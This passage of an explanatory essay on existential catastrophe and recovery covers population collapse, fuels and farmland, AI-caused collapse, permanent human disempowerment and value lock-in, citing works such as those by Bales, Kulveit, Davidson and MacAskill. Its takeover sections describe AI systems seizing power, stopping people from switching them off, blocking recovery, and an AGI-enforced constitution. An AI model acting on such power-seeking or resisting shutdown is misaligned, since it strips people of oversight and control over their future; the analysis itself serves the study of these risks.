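| Malthusian | They have more children when they are richer, until natural resources run short | Returns to its original size |
| Barro–Becker | They weigh higher incomes against the wages they give up to raise children | Less than half of what it would have been |

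The Barro–Becker model is the standard economic model of modern fertility. In a version by Alexandrie and Eden, populations partly recover from losses below about 13%, but larger losses grow over time because high wages make it costly to take time off work to raise children. Alexandrie and Eden warn against drawing firm conclusions from these figures, but they consider another result more robust. If a nuclear war killed half of all people and destroyed half of all capital, each survivor would have as much capital to work with as before. Wages would not change, so in standard economic models people would have no reason to change family size, and the population would stay 50% below its previous path.

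Alexandrie and Eden divide the percentage of all present and future lives lost in an event by the percentage of present lives lost. For extinction, this ratio is 1. Parfit's ranking requires a much lower ratio for catastrophes that leave survivors, but the ratio is also 1 for the nuclear war, and for a catastrophe of any size in the social determinants model.

Both chapters argue convincingly that population growth is not automatic, and that anyone who relies on it should explain why people would have more children. But neither shows that a collapse would be permanent, and there are several replies to their arguments.

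Conditions after a severe collapse would be very different from those in which fertility fell. One theory Geruso and Spears discuss is that, as societies grow richer, children stop supporting their parents and become a large expense. That change would probably reverse in a farming town without pensions or universities. Contraceptives would be scarce too. Geruso and Spears say nobody really knows why fertility has declined, so nobody can be sure it would rise again, but farming populations did grow for thousands of years.

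The Malthusian model also becomes more plausible in these conditions. Alexandrie and Eden note that economists generally consider it irrelevant to modern societies, because industry has loosened the limits that natural resources once set. A collapse could restore those limits. Eight million people would at first have far more farmland than they could use, and the model implies rapid growth when land is plentiful. At 0.5% a year, the population would return to eight billion in about 1,400 years, a trivial fraction of a billion years.

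People's preferences might also change. In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, a reply to Geruso and Spears's later book, Karpf complains that they dismiss this possibility out of hand. Their chapter is more cautious, citing a forecast that gives global fertility a 90% chance of staying below replacement until 2300, and so a 10% chance of a reversal. But repeated chances may not be enough for a small population. If eight million people halved in number every century and had a 10% chance of reversing the decline every three centuries, they would have only about four chances before fewer than 1,000 people remained, and about a one in three chance of a reversal overall. Changing preferences are therefore much more likely to prevent extinction in a world of eight billion than in a remnant with modern habits.

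Geruso and Spears's reasoning also makes a permanently small population unlikely, because if nothing holds fertility at replacement level, that would remain true after a collapse. A population with fertility that stays below replacement eventually dies out, and one with fertility that stays above it grows until something stops it. Low fertility could therefore cause a slow extinction or delay recovery for a long time, but it doesn't readily explain how a small society could last indefinitely without recovering.

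Finally, a population can shrink without losing any function. After the 50% loss in Alexandrie and Eden's example, the remaining four billion people might keep every technology we have. But that loss would halve the value of the future for someone who simply adds up lives, and it would be right at Greaves's looser cutoff.

It is much less clear whether eight million people could do so. Geruso and Spears argue that small societies have fewer specialists and fewer people to think of new ideas. They also struggle with costs that don't shrink with the population, such as the cost of deflecting an asteroid. If incomes per person were equal, a 0.1% tax on ten billion people would raise twice as much as a 50% tax on ten million.

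However, survivors could reuse earlier discoveries instead of making them again. Geruso and Spears stress that ideas are "non-rival", meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much for everyone else. Eight million people could use the discoveries of eight billion if the records survived and somebody could understand them. Well-kept libraries might therefore help a small population more than several centuries of growth would.

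Together, the replies suggest that low fertility is a greater threat after intermediate catastrophes than after the most destructive ones. Survivors who had to farm by hand would probably have large families again, but those who kept modern incomes and habits might not, and could become too few to maintain the industries those habits depend on.

### Fuels, metals and farmland

Survivors of a collapse might lack the energy to industrialize again. The first industrial revolution began with coal near the surface and rich ores, but people have already mined many of these deposits. Much of what remains is deeper or poorer, and extracting it takes powerful machines, which themselves need fuel and metal.

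This argument is much weaker for metals than for fuels, because burning coal destroys it but copper can be reused. Ruined cities would contain vast amounts of refined metal. Ord thinks rebuilding would probably be easier than building the first time, since reforging old iron takes less effort than smelting ore, and abandoned mines would give better access to coal than eighteenth-century miners had. This is most persuasive for a recovery within a few generations. Exposed steel rusts and mines flood, so people rebuilding after a thousand years would have less to work with.

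Without coal and oil, people could still use charcoal, running water and wind. Growing wood for charcoal takes up land that could grow food, and not every region has suitable rivers, so progress would be slower. Rodriguez likewise treats limited resources as a source of delay. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that resource depletion and soil erosion could make civilization considerably less resilient, but finds a direct link to extinction implausible. This leaves open whether a society that ran on charcoal could ever build power stations and chip factories. Nobody has tried to do so without fossil fuels, so it is hard to justify being confident either way.

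Resource losses also weaken one of the replies to the demographic argument. In the Malthusian model, a population grows back only to the level its natural resources can support. Alexandrie and Eden point out that if farmland were the limiting resource, permanently destroying some proportion of it would reduce the long-run population by the same proportion. If a war permanently ruined 40% of the world's farmland, the population would recover only to 60% of its former size.

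That would still leave more than four billion people, which is not a collapse. A resource shortage makes a collapse permanent only if some essential function needs the resource and nobody ever finds a substitute. Coal near the surface is the most plausible example, but most of the evidence suggests only that its substitutes are worse.

### When AI causes the collapse

MacAskill's estimate covers catastrophes in general. A collapse caused by AI might be harder to recover from, for reasons that depend on how the AI contributed to it.

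*Extinction of the human species* lists three main routes from AI to global catastrophe: more destructive warfare, faster progress in dangerous fields such as biology, and loss of control over a highly capable system. A pathogen designed with AI's help would kill people but leave roads, tools and seed stores intact, whereas a war would also destroy capital, as in Alexandrie and Eden's example.

A failed takeover attempt might do both, and the fight against it could add to the damage. People fighting a networked system would have good reason to cut power lines, destroy data centers and shut down communications, because the system would rely on them. Even if they won, the survivors might have destroyed much of what they needed to rebuild.

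They might also know less than survivors would today. If automated systems had run farms, factories and hospitals for decades, few people would have practiced doing the work themselves. Suppose 10,000 people can currently run some essential process without automation, and that everyone has the same independent 0.1% chance of surviving a catastrophe. The chance that all 10,000 die is about 1 in 22,000. If automation had reduced their number to 500, the chance that nobody with the skill survived would be about 61%. Such a decline may hardly matter in normal times, yet make a catastrophe likely to eliminate the skill. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why the estimates for today's society may not hold for a more automated one.

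Automation could also make distant places fail together. Optimists rely heavily on people being spread across the world, since a disaster that ruins one continent may spare another. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. A town in New Zealand, thousands of miles from the fighting, could still lose its water supply if its pumps ran on software that depended on a data center in Virginia.

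AI might also help survivors. They could use a model stored on a working computer with its own solar panel to learn medicine, chemistry and machine repair. This would help most in the first few decades, before the hardware wore out, and only if survivors were willing to use the technology that had nearly destroyed them.

Some survivors might refuse to build advanced AI again, but even a permanent refusal need not prevent recovery. A society that regained electricity, modern medicine and science without advanced AI would have restored nearly every function that people valued. It would also avoid the danger of developing AI a second time. Whether that counts as full recovery depends on how much of the future's value one thinks only AI could provide.

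Recovery would be harder if the AI systems were still running and working against the survivors. People can relearn lost skills and find substitutes for coal, but a capable opponent could respond to each attempt to rebuild. It could also search for remote communities that a pandemic or nuclear winter would have missed. The high estimates of recovery assume no such opponent, so they offer little reassurance here.

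## Permanent human disempowerment

People could also lose control of their future without losing their lives, cities or technology. One test of whether this has happened is whether people can still set the aims that AI systems work towards, contest the systems' decisions, and replace the systems. Sienicki and Sienicki use a similar test, and add that people can have meaningful influence without supervising every action or understanding every component.

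Suppose a city lets an AI system run its hospitals. The council can tell the system to treat children first, patients can appeal to a panel of doctors, and the city could return to human administrators within a year. This is delegation, even if the system makes every routine decision. The city has lost control if the system ignores the council's instructions, the panel approves whatever the system recommends, and nobody is left who can run a hospital without it. The council might still meet every week and vote on hospital policy. If a fault locked the council out for a month before engineers restored its access, the loss of control would be temporary.

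The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. AI systems dominate people if they have illegitimate power over them. They incapacitate people by taking away their ability to build good lives, for example by depriving them of food, shelter or friendship. They disenfranchise humanity if humans lose their influence over how civilization develops. Permanent disempowerment is a lasting form of disenfranchisement. (A dictator who used AI to lock in his rule would not disenfranchise humanity in this sense, because a human would still be in charge.)

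### Takeover

The argument that AI systems might seize power usually runs as follows. Companies build systems that outperform people in many fields and deploy them in large numbers, including in armies and financial markets. Some of these systems pursue goals, and they try to acquire more money, computers and political influence because these help with almost any goal. Developers don't know how to ensure that a system's goals include respect for people. If the systems can coordinate, they may take control. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, uses similar premises to conclude that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

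Bales points out that AI systems could gain power without people losing any. A scientist who cures cancer may become rich and influential, but her patients gain too. A takeover disempowers humanity only if AI systems take power from people or use their own power against them. Bales argues that they might, because they could compete with people for land, energy and other resources, or benefit from directing human labor. They would also have reason to stop people from switching them off or building rival systems.

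The incentive of AI systems to prevent human interference matters most for recovery. AI systems that had taken control would still have reason to block every attempt to recover, whereas survivors of an asteroid strike or a finished war could keep trying to rebuild without such opposition.

With a constant 0.1% chance each year, the farming towns were almost certain to recover eventually. Suppose people under AI rule start with the same annual chance of regaining control, but the systems learn from each failed attempt, so the annual chance halves every century. The chance that people ever succeed is then only about 18%.

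Bales also argues that weak AI systems couldn't control people and that overwhelmingly strong ones might have little reason to, since people would be neither useful nor dangerous to them. The strong ones could still change the world in ways that harmed people. The argument that AI systems would seek control is strongest for those in between, in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone." Even there, force might be a poor strategy, because people would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled. Trade could be a safer way to obtain human labor and keep the peace.

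Whether a system would seek control also depends on the scope of its goals. A system that has to give advice on one share purchase within the next minute has no use for control of civilization, but one that tries to make as much money as possible, with no time limit, might. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and he considers the case for expecting this speculative. But a system with enough power and reason to seize control would probably have enough to keep it, so the argument that a takeover would last is stronger than the argument that one will happen.

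### Gradual disempowerment

People might lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because the institutions depend on them. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.

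Economic disempowerment begins with ordinary competition. A company that lets AI choose its investments and suppliers can act faster than one that waits for managers to approve each decision, so cautious companies have to copy it or lose business. Students and employers stop investing in skills they expect AI to have soon, which makes people even less competitive. About 60% of US economic output now goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If wages disappear, people have less to spend, strikes lose their power, and companies have less reason to produce what people want.

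Workers might get little warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that teams of people and AI assistants may displace people working alone before AI replaces people altogether. If the assistants distort the values that these teams express in their work, the work could drift away from what people care about while people are still doing part of it.

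Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI profits to today's "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated police and weapons would remove that restraint, and surveillance systems could help a government stop a protest movement while it was still small.

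Human involvement has also limited harmful ideas, since an ideology that destroyed its followers would have nobody left to spread it. AI systems could keep spreading it after its followers were gone. *Memetic Capture* (2026) adds that people may not notice cultural disempowerment because culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge it, so it would feel to them like a change in what they wanted.

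If a healthy government responded to a failing economy by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, people would depend on the government for their livelihood just as it stopped depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues call it "relative disempowerment" when people remain wealthy but their share of influence shrinks, and "absolute disempowerment" when they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy. They argue that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

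### Would everyone lose power?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that all humans would lose power. Some people would own the AI companies, so profits would replace wages as their income. They could have AI invest for them, and governments could tax anything that AI systems earned for themselves. Power might end up with a few owners and officials, but humans would still hold it. Davidson asks why the few dozen people in charge, with truthful AI advisers to warn them, would compete so fiercely that they lost control too. He guesses that if developers solve technical alignment, so that AI systems do what people intend, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

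This is a good reason to doubt that all humans would lose power, but ownership may protect people less than Davidson suggests. Property rights protect owners only as far as the state is willing to enforce them. Someone who loses her savings today can still earn wages, but someone who lives entirely on investments could lose everything at once. People can also lose control of what they nominally own. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how to spend it. English kings resisted giving up such powers, and one was executed and another deposed, so their history gives little reason to expect a smooth transition.

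Davidson also builds the most convincing version of the scenario he can, and finds it more plausible than he expected. In this version, many companies sell AI systems that don't seek power but whose aims differ somewhat from their customers'. People who let these systems act freely do better than their neighbors, and adopt beliefs that justify doing so, for example that AI systems deserve a share of the world's resources. They prefer systems that play down the long-term danger. People who want to keep control become a shrinking minority.

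In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. New technology has often provoked organized resistance, from the Luddites who attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, so they may be better at organizing. Countries would also follow different paths, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese Communist Party controls China's economy more tightly. Jedlička therefore expects some trajectories to branch or reverse, and doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent".

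Resistance seems likely, but it may not succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breakers' revolts were often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect automated security forces to make revolts harder. Differences between countries help only if the countries that keep their people in control can withstand competition. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to preserve that control, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence.

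A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* proposes a technical solution: making AI systems "corrigible", meaning that they let people correct them. This would help, but it matters who does the correcting. A system that obeys every order from the finance ministry does not help citizens who have lost their influence over the ministry.

### Disempowerment spirals

Davidson argues that people can respond to a gradual danger as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have better AI to help them. This assumes they will still be able to respond. *Disempowerment spirals* (Raymond Douglas and Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2025) explains how they might lose that ability. In a disempowerment spiral, a threat weakens people's capacity to respond to it, which allows the threat to grow and weaken that capacity further. The capacity to respond includes reasoning (noticing the problem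 and working out what to do), coordination (working together) and implementation (carrying out the plan).

One example is a city that gradually falls under the control of organized crime. The gang intimidates witnesses, so the police learn less about it, and corrupts officers, so the police can do less with what they know. People who might otherwise have organized against the gang stay silent because of its reputation.

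To illustrate where the point of no return might fall, suppose the city starts with 200 honest officers and a gang of 50, and that breaking up the gang takes one honest officer per member. Each year, the gang grows by 25% and corrupts one officer for every five members it had at the start of the year.

| Year | Gang members | Honest officers | Can the police break up the gang? |
|---|---|---|---|
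| 0 | 50 | 200 | Yes |
| 2 | 78 | 178 | Yes |
| 4 | 122 | 142 | Yes |
| 5 | 153 | 118 | No |
| 8 | 298 | 2 | No |

By the fifth year, the city can no longer recover on its own. Almost 60% of its police are still honest at that point, but three years later hardly any are. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt think spirals typically pass the point of no return well before they reach their end state, and that people usually can't pinpoint when this happens.

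The city might still recover after the fifth year if the national government sent in its own police. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt allow for outside intervention of this kind. But if humanity as a whole passed such a threshold, there would be nobody outside to help.

Douglas and Cotton-Barratt admit they have no tight argument that most existential risks work like this. The example also assumes the city does nothing for five years. If it had acted in the third year, it would have had 162 honest officers against 98 gang members. New technology could strengthen people's ability to respond, as Davidson hopes. His advice to wait is sound if that ability grows faster than the problem, but nobody can be sure it will. Waiting for clear proof is risky because rising wages and changing preferences could hide the problem for years.

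### Could people regain control?

Disempowerment is permanent only if every way for humans to regain power stays blocked. People might win power back, the AI systems might return it, or a rival system might end those systems' control.

People have overthrown many regimes that looked secure, but those regimes depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could stop cooperating. A fully automated state would not need their cooperation, and after an AI takeover, people would also face a capable opponent.

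After a gradual loss of control, the main obstacle might instead be dependence. If AI systems grew the food and ran the power grid, people couldn't just switch them off. But they could spend thirty years training farmers and engineers first, if nobody stopped them. A population that still had money and legal rights might manage this, if it wanted to. Gradual disempowerment is therefore less clearly permanent than a takeover, at least until somebody or something begins to enforce it.

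AI systems might also return power voluntarily. Bales mentions that disempowerment could be temporary if a system left the Goldilocks zone by growing so strong that people could neither help nor threaten it. It might then leave them alone, particularly if its goals were narrow. But people might not regain everything they had lost. If AI systems left humanity the Earth and kept everything beyond it, people would govern themselves again but have only a small part of the future once open to them.

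Bales suggests that if no single system were dominant, people might ally with some AI systems against others. An alliance would restore human control only if the winning system honored the agreement, and people would have much less leverage after the fighting ended. The AI systems might also agree to divide power among themselves. Constant conflict between them might not help either, because a long succession of AI rulers, each overthrowing the last, would leave humanity permanently disempowered even though no particular ruler or set of values had been locked in.

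If each of these three ways to recover had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 27%. They probably aren't independent, since a system strong enough to suppress every human revolt might well be able to defeat its rivals too. The claim that a takeover would be permanent therefore relies heavily on the assumption that the systems in charge would be far stronger than anyone who opposed them.

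### The case for benevolent AI rule

A permanent loss of control might not destroy much of the future's value. Davidson argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good, and that refusing could be a grave mistake. He describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and says that leaving important decisions to them once better AI exists would be like leaving those decisions to a ten-year-old. On this view, people should care much more about how good the decisions are for them than about who makes them.

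Kulveit and colleagues would consider it an enormous loss of potential if humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing, even if living standards never fell below today's. Bales discusses the view that having power over people can be a form of domination even if nobody uses it against them. For example, a servant is still at the mercy of a master who never gives a harsh order.

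Not all power over people is domination, however. Bales borrows the example of an honorable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays in which position, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Players can leave a team, which weakens the argument that a benevolent AI ruler would be like this coach. If people could dismiss the AI, they would only have delegated power to it, but if they couldn't, their grandchildren would live under a ruler they had never agreed to. Their contentment wouldn't prove consent if the AI had shaped what they wanted.

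Like the comfortable regime considered earlier, benevolent AI rule might not count as an existential catastrophe under Greaves's definition. If a self-governing future is worth 100, someone who cares only about welfare might value benevolent AI rule at 95, or even 110. Someone else could think losing self-government is a grave wrong without believing it destroys more than half of the future's value.

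The welfare argument depends on the AI ruler being benevolent and staying that way. Suppose self-government is worth 100, while AI rule has an 80% chance of being worth 110 and a 20% chance of being worth nothing. If people can never replace the AI, the expected value of AI rule is 88, which is less than that of self-government. If they can replace a bad ruler early enough to regain the full 100, the expected value rises to 108. If they dismissed a good ruler by mistake, they would still have 100.

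Keeping the power of dismissal comes out better on these figures, but they assume that people would govern themselves well. If self-government were worth only 50, perhaps because people kept fighting wars, and people dismissed every AI ruler regardless of its merits, the result would be 50 instead of 88. The case for giving up control permanently therefore assumes that people have poor judgement, as well as that AI would govern well.

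## Lock-in of values and institutions

A human government could also become impossible to replace. A dictatorship or a contented democracy might use AI to make its system of government permanent. People would still be in charge, but later generations would be unable to change the system they lived under.

Institutional lock-in fixes who holds power and by what rules, while value lock-in fixes what powerful people or systems aim for. A constitution that guaranteed every adult a vote forever, but left voters free to change their minds about everything else, would lock in an institution but few values. If governments rose and fell for a million years but every one of them treated conscious machines as property, a value would last even though none of the institutions did. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, William MacAskill argues that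 it matters much more whether values persist than whether any particular person or regime does.

### What counts as lock-in

The term "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can escape, but MacAskill objects that this leaves out some of the central cases. An immortal dictator could free his subjects whenever he liked, but he might never want to. *What is lock-in?* compares several definitions, including one by Stafforini and Vandermerwe that would cover this case. Under their definition, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. A strict reading of this would miss a society that alternates forever between boom and bust, because neither phase lasts even though people never get out of the cycle.

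MacAskill prefers the definition that Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Under this definition, lock-in can happen long before the final arrangement exists. For example, if the United States rather than China became the dominant power after the invention of superintelligent AI, many possible futures would already be very unlikely, even if the US system of government later changed beyond recognition.

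This broader concept of lock-in helps in deciding when to act, though MacAskill accepts that it doesn't sharply distinguish lock-in from other lasting influence. Lock-in is unrecoverable only if the values or the distribution of power last indefinitely.

### Why past regimes ended

Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent, and some have destroyed rival groups. MacAskill gives the example of Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Holding power forever is much harder than destroying a rival, and nobody has done it yet.

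One reason rulers have not locked in their values is that they die. Mary I of England burned Protestants at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but she died after five years on the throne, and her half-sister Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. Advanced AI might let a ruler avoid succession. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AI to closely imitate him. Stalin could then have ruled indefinitely, with a copy of himself in every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. Faster medical research might also allow biological rulers to stop aging.

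An army of copies would be hard to rebel against, as would other automated forces. But a ruler might not need an army. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose designers choose their preferences, and he thinks parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A regime could then create subjects who sincerely approved of it, and would have no reason to watch them.

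Foreign armies have ended regimes, as in Germany in 1945, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Even without a world government, individual states could be safe from invasion if defending territory became much easier than attacking it, a condition called defense-dominance. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, because attackers eventually found new weapons. But if people had already invented nearly everything that can be invented, the side with the advantage might keep it.

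Values also change without a war or a revolt, because children don't fully share their parents' beliefs. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's suggestion that science advances mainly as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, long lives and designed children could end it even in a free society. People might also learn to edit their own minds. A believer could then make his faith immune to evidence, and social pressure could lead ordinary people to make themselves unable to doubt whatever their community considered decent.

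Most of these technologies don't exist. MacAskill argues only that the constant change of the past is weak evidence that change will continue once they do, just as a roulette ball's unpredictable motion is weak evidence that it won't settle in a slot.

### A constitution enforced by AI

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe the mechanism in most detail. In MacAskill's summary, a dominant power, which could be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government, wants to make a constitution permanent. It also has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. It then takes four steps:

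1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives this AGI the power to enforce the constitution, for example by designing all military and police robots to obey it and to stop anyone from building disloyal ones.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that the working versions still have the same goals after years of learning.

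MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court. Two rival countries could make a treaty permanent in much the same way, provided each could verify that the other's robots would obey it.

The procedure could cause lock-in even without a tyrant. Nine-tenths of the population might vote for the constitution, and their great-grandchildren would still be unable to repeal it. The procedure works only if developers can give an AGI exactly the goal they intend and confirm later that it still has that goal. People who warn of an AI takeover usually assume that developers can't do this. Better alignment techniques would therefore make an AI takeover less likely but make it easier for people to lock in their own rule.

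There is little evidence that any of this would work. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in his Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". He had no in-depth technical report to support it, only some informal notes by Riedel. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since supplied a much fuller argument, but nobody has run an institution this way for even a decade.

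Competition could end a lock-in, because a state that can't change its rules may lose to rivals that can. MacAskill replies that a small lead in AI could quickly become overwhelming, leaving no serious rivals, or that defense could become so much easier than attack that even weak states would be safe. Both are guesses about future technology. A better reply may be that a locked-in constitution could fix only who controls the government, leaving the government free to adopt any weapon or economic policy.

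**Expansion into space.** The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a government on Earth could wait more than 100,000 years for a reply from its most distant colonies. The colonies might change in the meantime, although a founder could send a copy of the enforcing AGI with every ship. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, also argues that star systems may be very easy to defend. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances and hit precise targets, while defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. If so, Earth could not retake a rebellious colony, and outsiders could not free a colony from its own rulers. Expansion makes a single permanent regime less likely but makes it more likely that territory is divided permanently, with most of the stars kept by whoever was strongest or richest when settlement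 began.

**Technical error.** Backups protect against damage to the AGI, but they would also preserve any mistake in its original goal. Such a mistake would not necessarily end the lock-in, and might just lock in something the founders never wanted. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of *Beyond Existential Risk*, suggests that because rational agents sometimes have reason to act at random, some random act might, over a very long time, give people a chance to escape. But a careful AGI could randomize only where the result would not threaten its control.

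**Shifting interpretation.** The same commenter argues that an AGI would keep learning, and that new experiences could change the meaning of the concepts in its goals. Suppose the constitution protects "persons", by which the founders meant human beings. A thousand years later, the AGI has to decide whether someone who has replaced most of her brain with electronics is a person. Reloading the original AGI may not help, because it never considered the question either, and telling it what has happened since might change its concepts too. The regime could therefore end up far from what the founders intended, but its subjects would not necessarily gain any way to end it.

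### How long a regime could last

Even a small chance of failure matters over a long enough period. If a regime has a 5% chance of falling each century, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and its chance of lasting 10,000 years is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. To have a 50% chance of lasting a billion years, its chance of falling each century would have to be about 1 in 14 million.

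A regime with a constant failure rate, however low, eventually collapses. A regime has a real chance of lasting forever only if its failure rate falls towards zero fast enough that the rates for all future centuries add up to a finite total. The table compares three regimes that all start with a 5% chance of collapsing in the first century.

| Chance of falling in each century | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 10,000 years | A billion years |
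|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 5% divided by the number of the century (2.5% in the second, 1.7% in the third) | 86% | 77% | 43% |
| Halves every century | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the middle row, the rates decline towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite, so the regime is certain to fall eventually. This makes little practical difference, because the regime has a 43% chance of surviving until the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

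MacAskill describes how a failure rate might fall in this way. The leaders of a new world government can secure their power for only ten years, but they use that time to make it very likely that they will keep it for another 20. They use those 20 years to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the leaders have a 5% chance of losing power in each period, regardless of its length, they have about a 25% chance of surviving the 27 periods needed to pass a billion years. If every period lasted ten years, they would have only a 0.6% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

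The argument depends on each period of security buying a longer one, and the early periods are probably the hardest, because the rulers don't yet have the technology they need. For the regime in the bottom row of the table, about half of the total risk of falling comes in the first century. People's best chance of recovery would therefore come early, perhaps when the regime still looked temporary. (Even then, whatever replaced it might be no better.)

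MacAskill thinks the first steps towards lock-in could come well before AGI. He suggests that the founders of the United States may already have taken some. Their liberal values have survived in recognizable form for over 250 years, and if the country develops superintelligence first and builds those values into AI-enforced institutions, the founders will have influenced the whole future. MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in at least as likely as extinction this century, a judgement that depends heavily on AGI arriving soon and on somebody wanting to use it for lock-in.

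### Partial lock-in

Some lock-ins would destroy only a small part of the future's value. *Beyond Existential Risk* examines whether these matter, in a critique of Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle, which tells people who want to do the most good to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argue that following this principle exclusively would make sense if nearly all possible futures were either extremely good or close to worthless, a view they call Dichotomy. Choices would then matter almost entirely through their effect on the chance of catastrophe.

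Their counterexample is a future in which terrorists can make weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in some authoritarian control and make civilization 5% less valuable at all later times. MacAskill and Assadi calculate the effect of such a choice in two parts:

Change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

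Here P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid one. The subscript x marks the action, and b marks the baseline of doing nothing useful. If the future is worth 100 without the world government, the gain in safety is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the change in quality is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The world government makes the future worse by 4 overall, although Maxipok recommends it. It would be worthwhile only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

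A 5% loss is far below both cutoffs Greaves considers reasonable, so this lock-in isn't an existential catastrophe, but the expected loss is as large as that from a 5% chance of extinction.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, but would then achieve only 10% of the value of the best feasible future. He says these figures are close to his own views. Eliminating the 20% risk would gain 2% of the best future's value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72%. These gains measure the size of each problem, and he acknowledges that improving surviving futures may be harder than reducing the risk.

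One of several arguments for the two-way view is Bostrom's suggestion that many civilizations that are good enough will gradually converge on the best path. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid finding out.

Others may think there is a low limit to how good a future can be. A hundred billion happy people living in freedom and peace might already be close to that limit, and few of us would accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a chance of something better. Most futures in which humanity survived could then be nearly as good as possible. But MacAskill and Assadi argue that there is no matching limit to how bad a future can be, since more suffering always makes things worse. Bad futures would then range from slightly bad to horrific, instead of clustering near zero value.

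The best uses of resources may also be thousands of times better than ordinary ones, so a civilization that missed them would achieve almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi take no position on this, but point out that different groups may divide the resources. If a group that used them ideally held 30% of the stars, the future would be at least 30% as good as possible. The commenter who raised the problem of shifting concepts replies that if there were vast numbers of groups, their differences would average out, and most surviving futures would have a similar value. This would follow if the groups' values were independent, but they probably would not be, because the groups would share a history and a bad rule for dividing territory could affect all of them at once.

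Cotton-Barratt defends a weaker version, which seems the most plausible. He suspects most lock-ins that predictably move civilization away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. These would count as existential catastrophes even on Greaves's stricter cutoff. He also treats Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which may be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Another commenter adds that Maxipok is easier to coordinate around, because the United States, China and Russia are much more likely to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values to make permanent.

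Nobody has good evidence on how many lock-ins would be mild. If a lock-in that destroys 10% of the future's value is ten times as likely as one that destroys 95%, the two kinds do about equal harm in expectation. If the severe kind is more common, as Cotton-Barratt expects, the mild kind adds little to the total expected harm.

### Good lock-ins and open societies

A permanent ban on torture would be a lock-in but not a catastrophe. A lock-in might increase the future's expected value by protecting good institutions.

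It is hard to know which institutions are good. The citizens of ancient Athens might happily have made both their democracy and slavery permanent. Nearly every voter could have approved, because slaves had no vote. A popular constitution today can also contain a terrible mistake, because the people or minds who will suffer from it may not exist yet and so can't vote on it.

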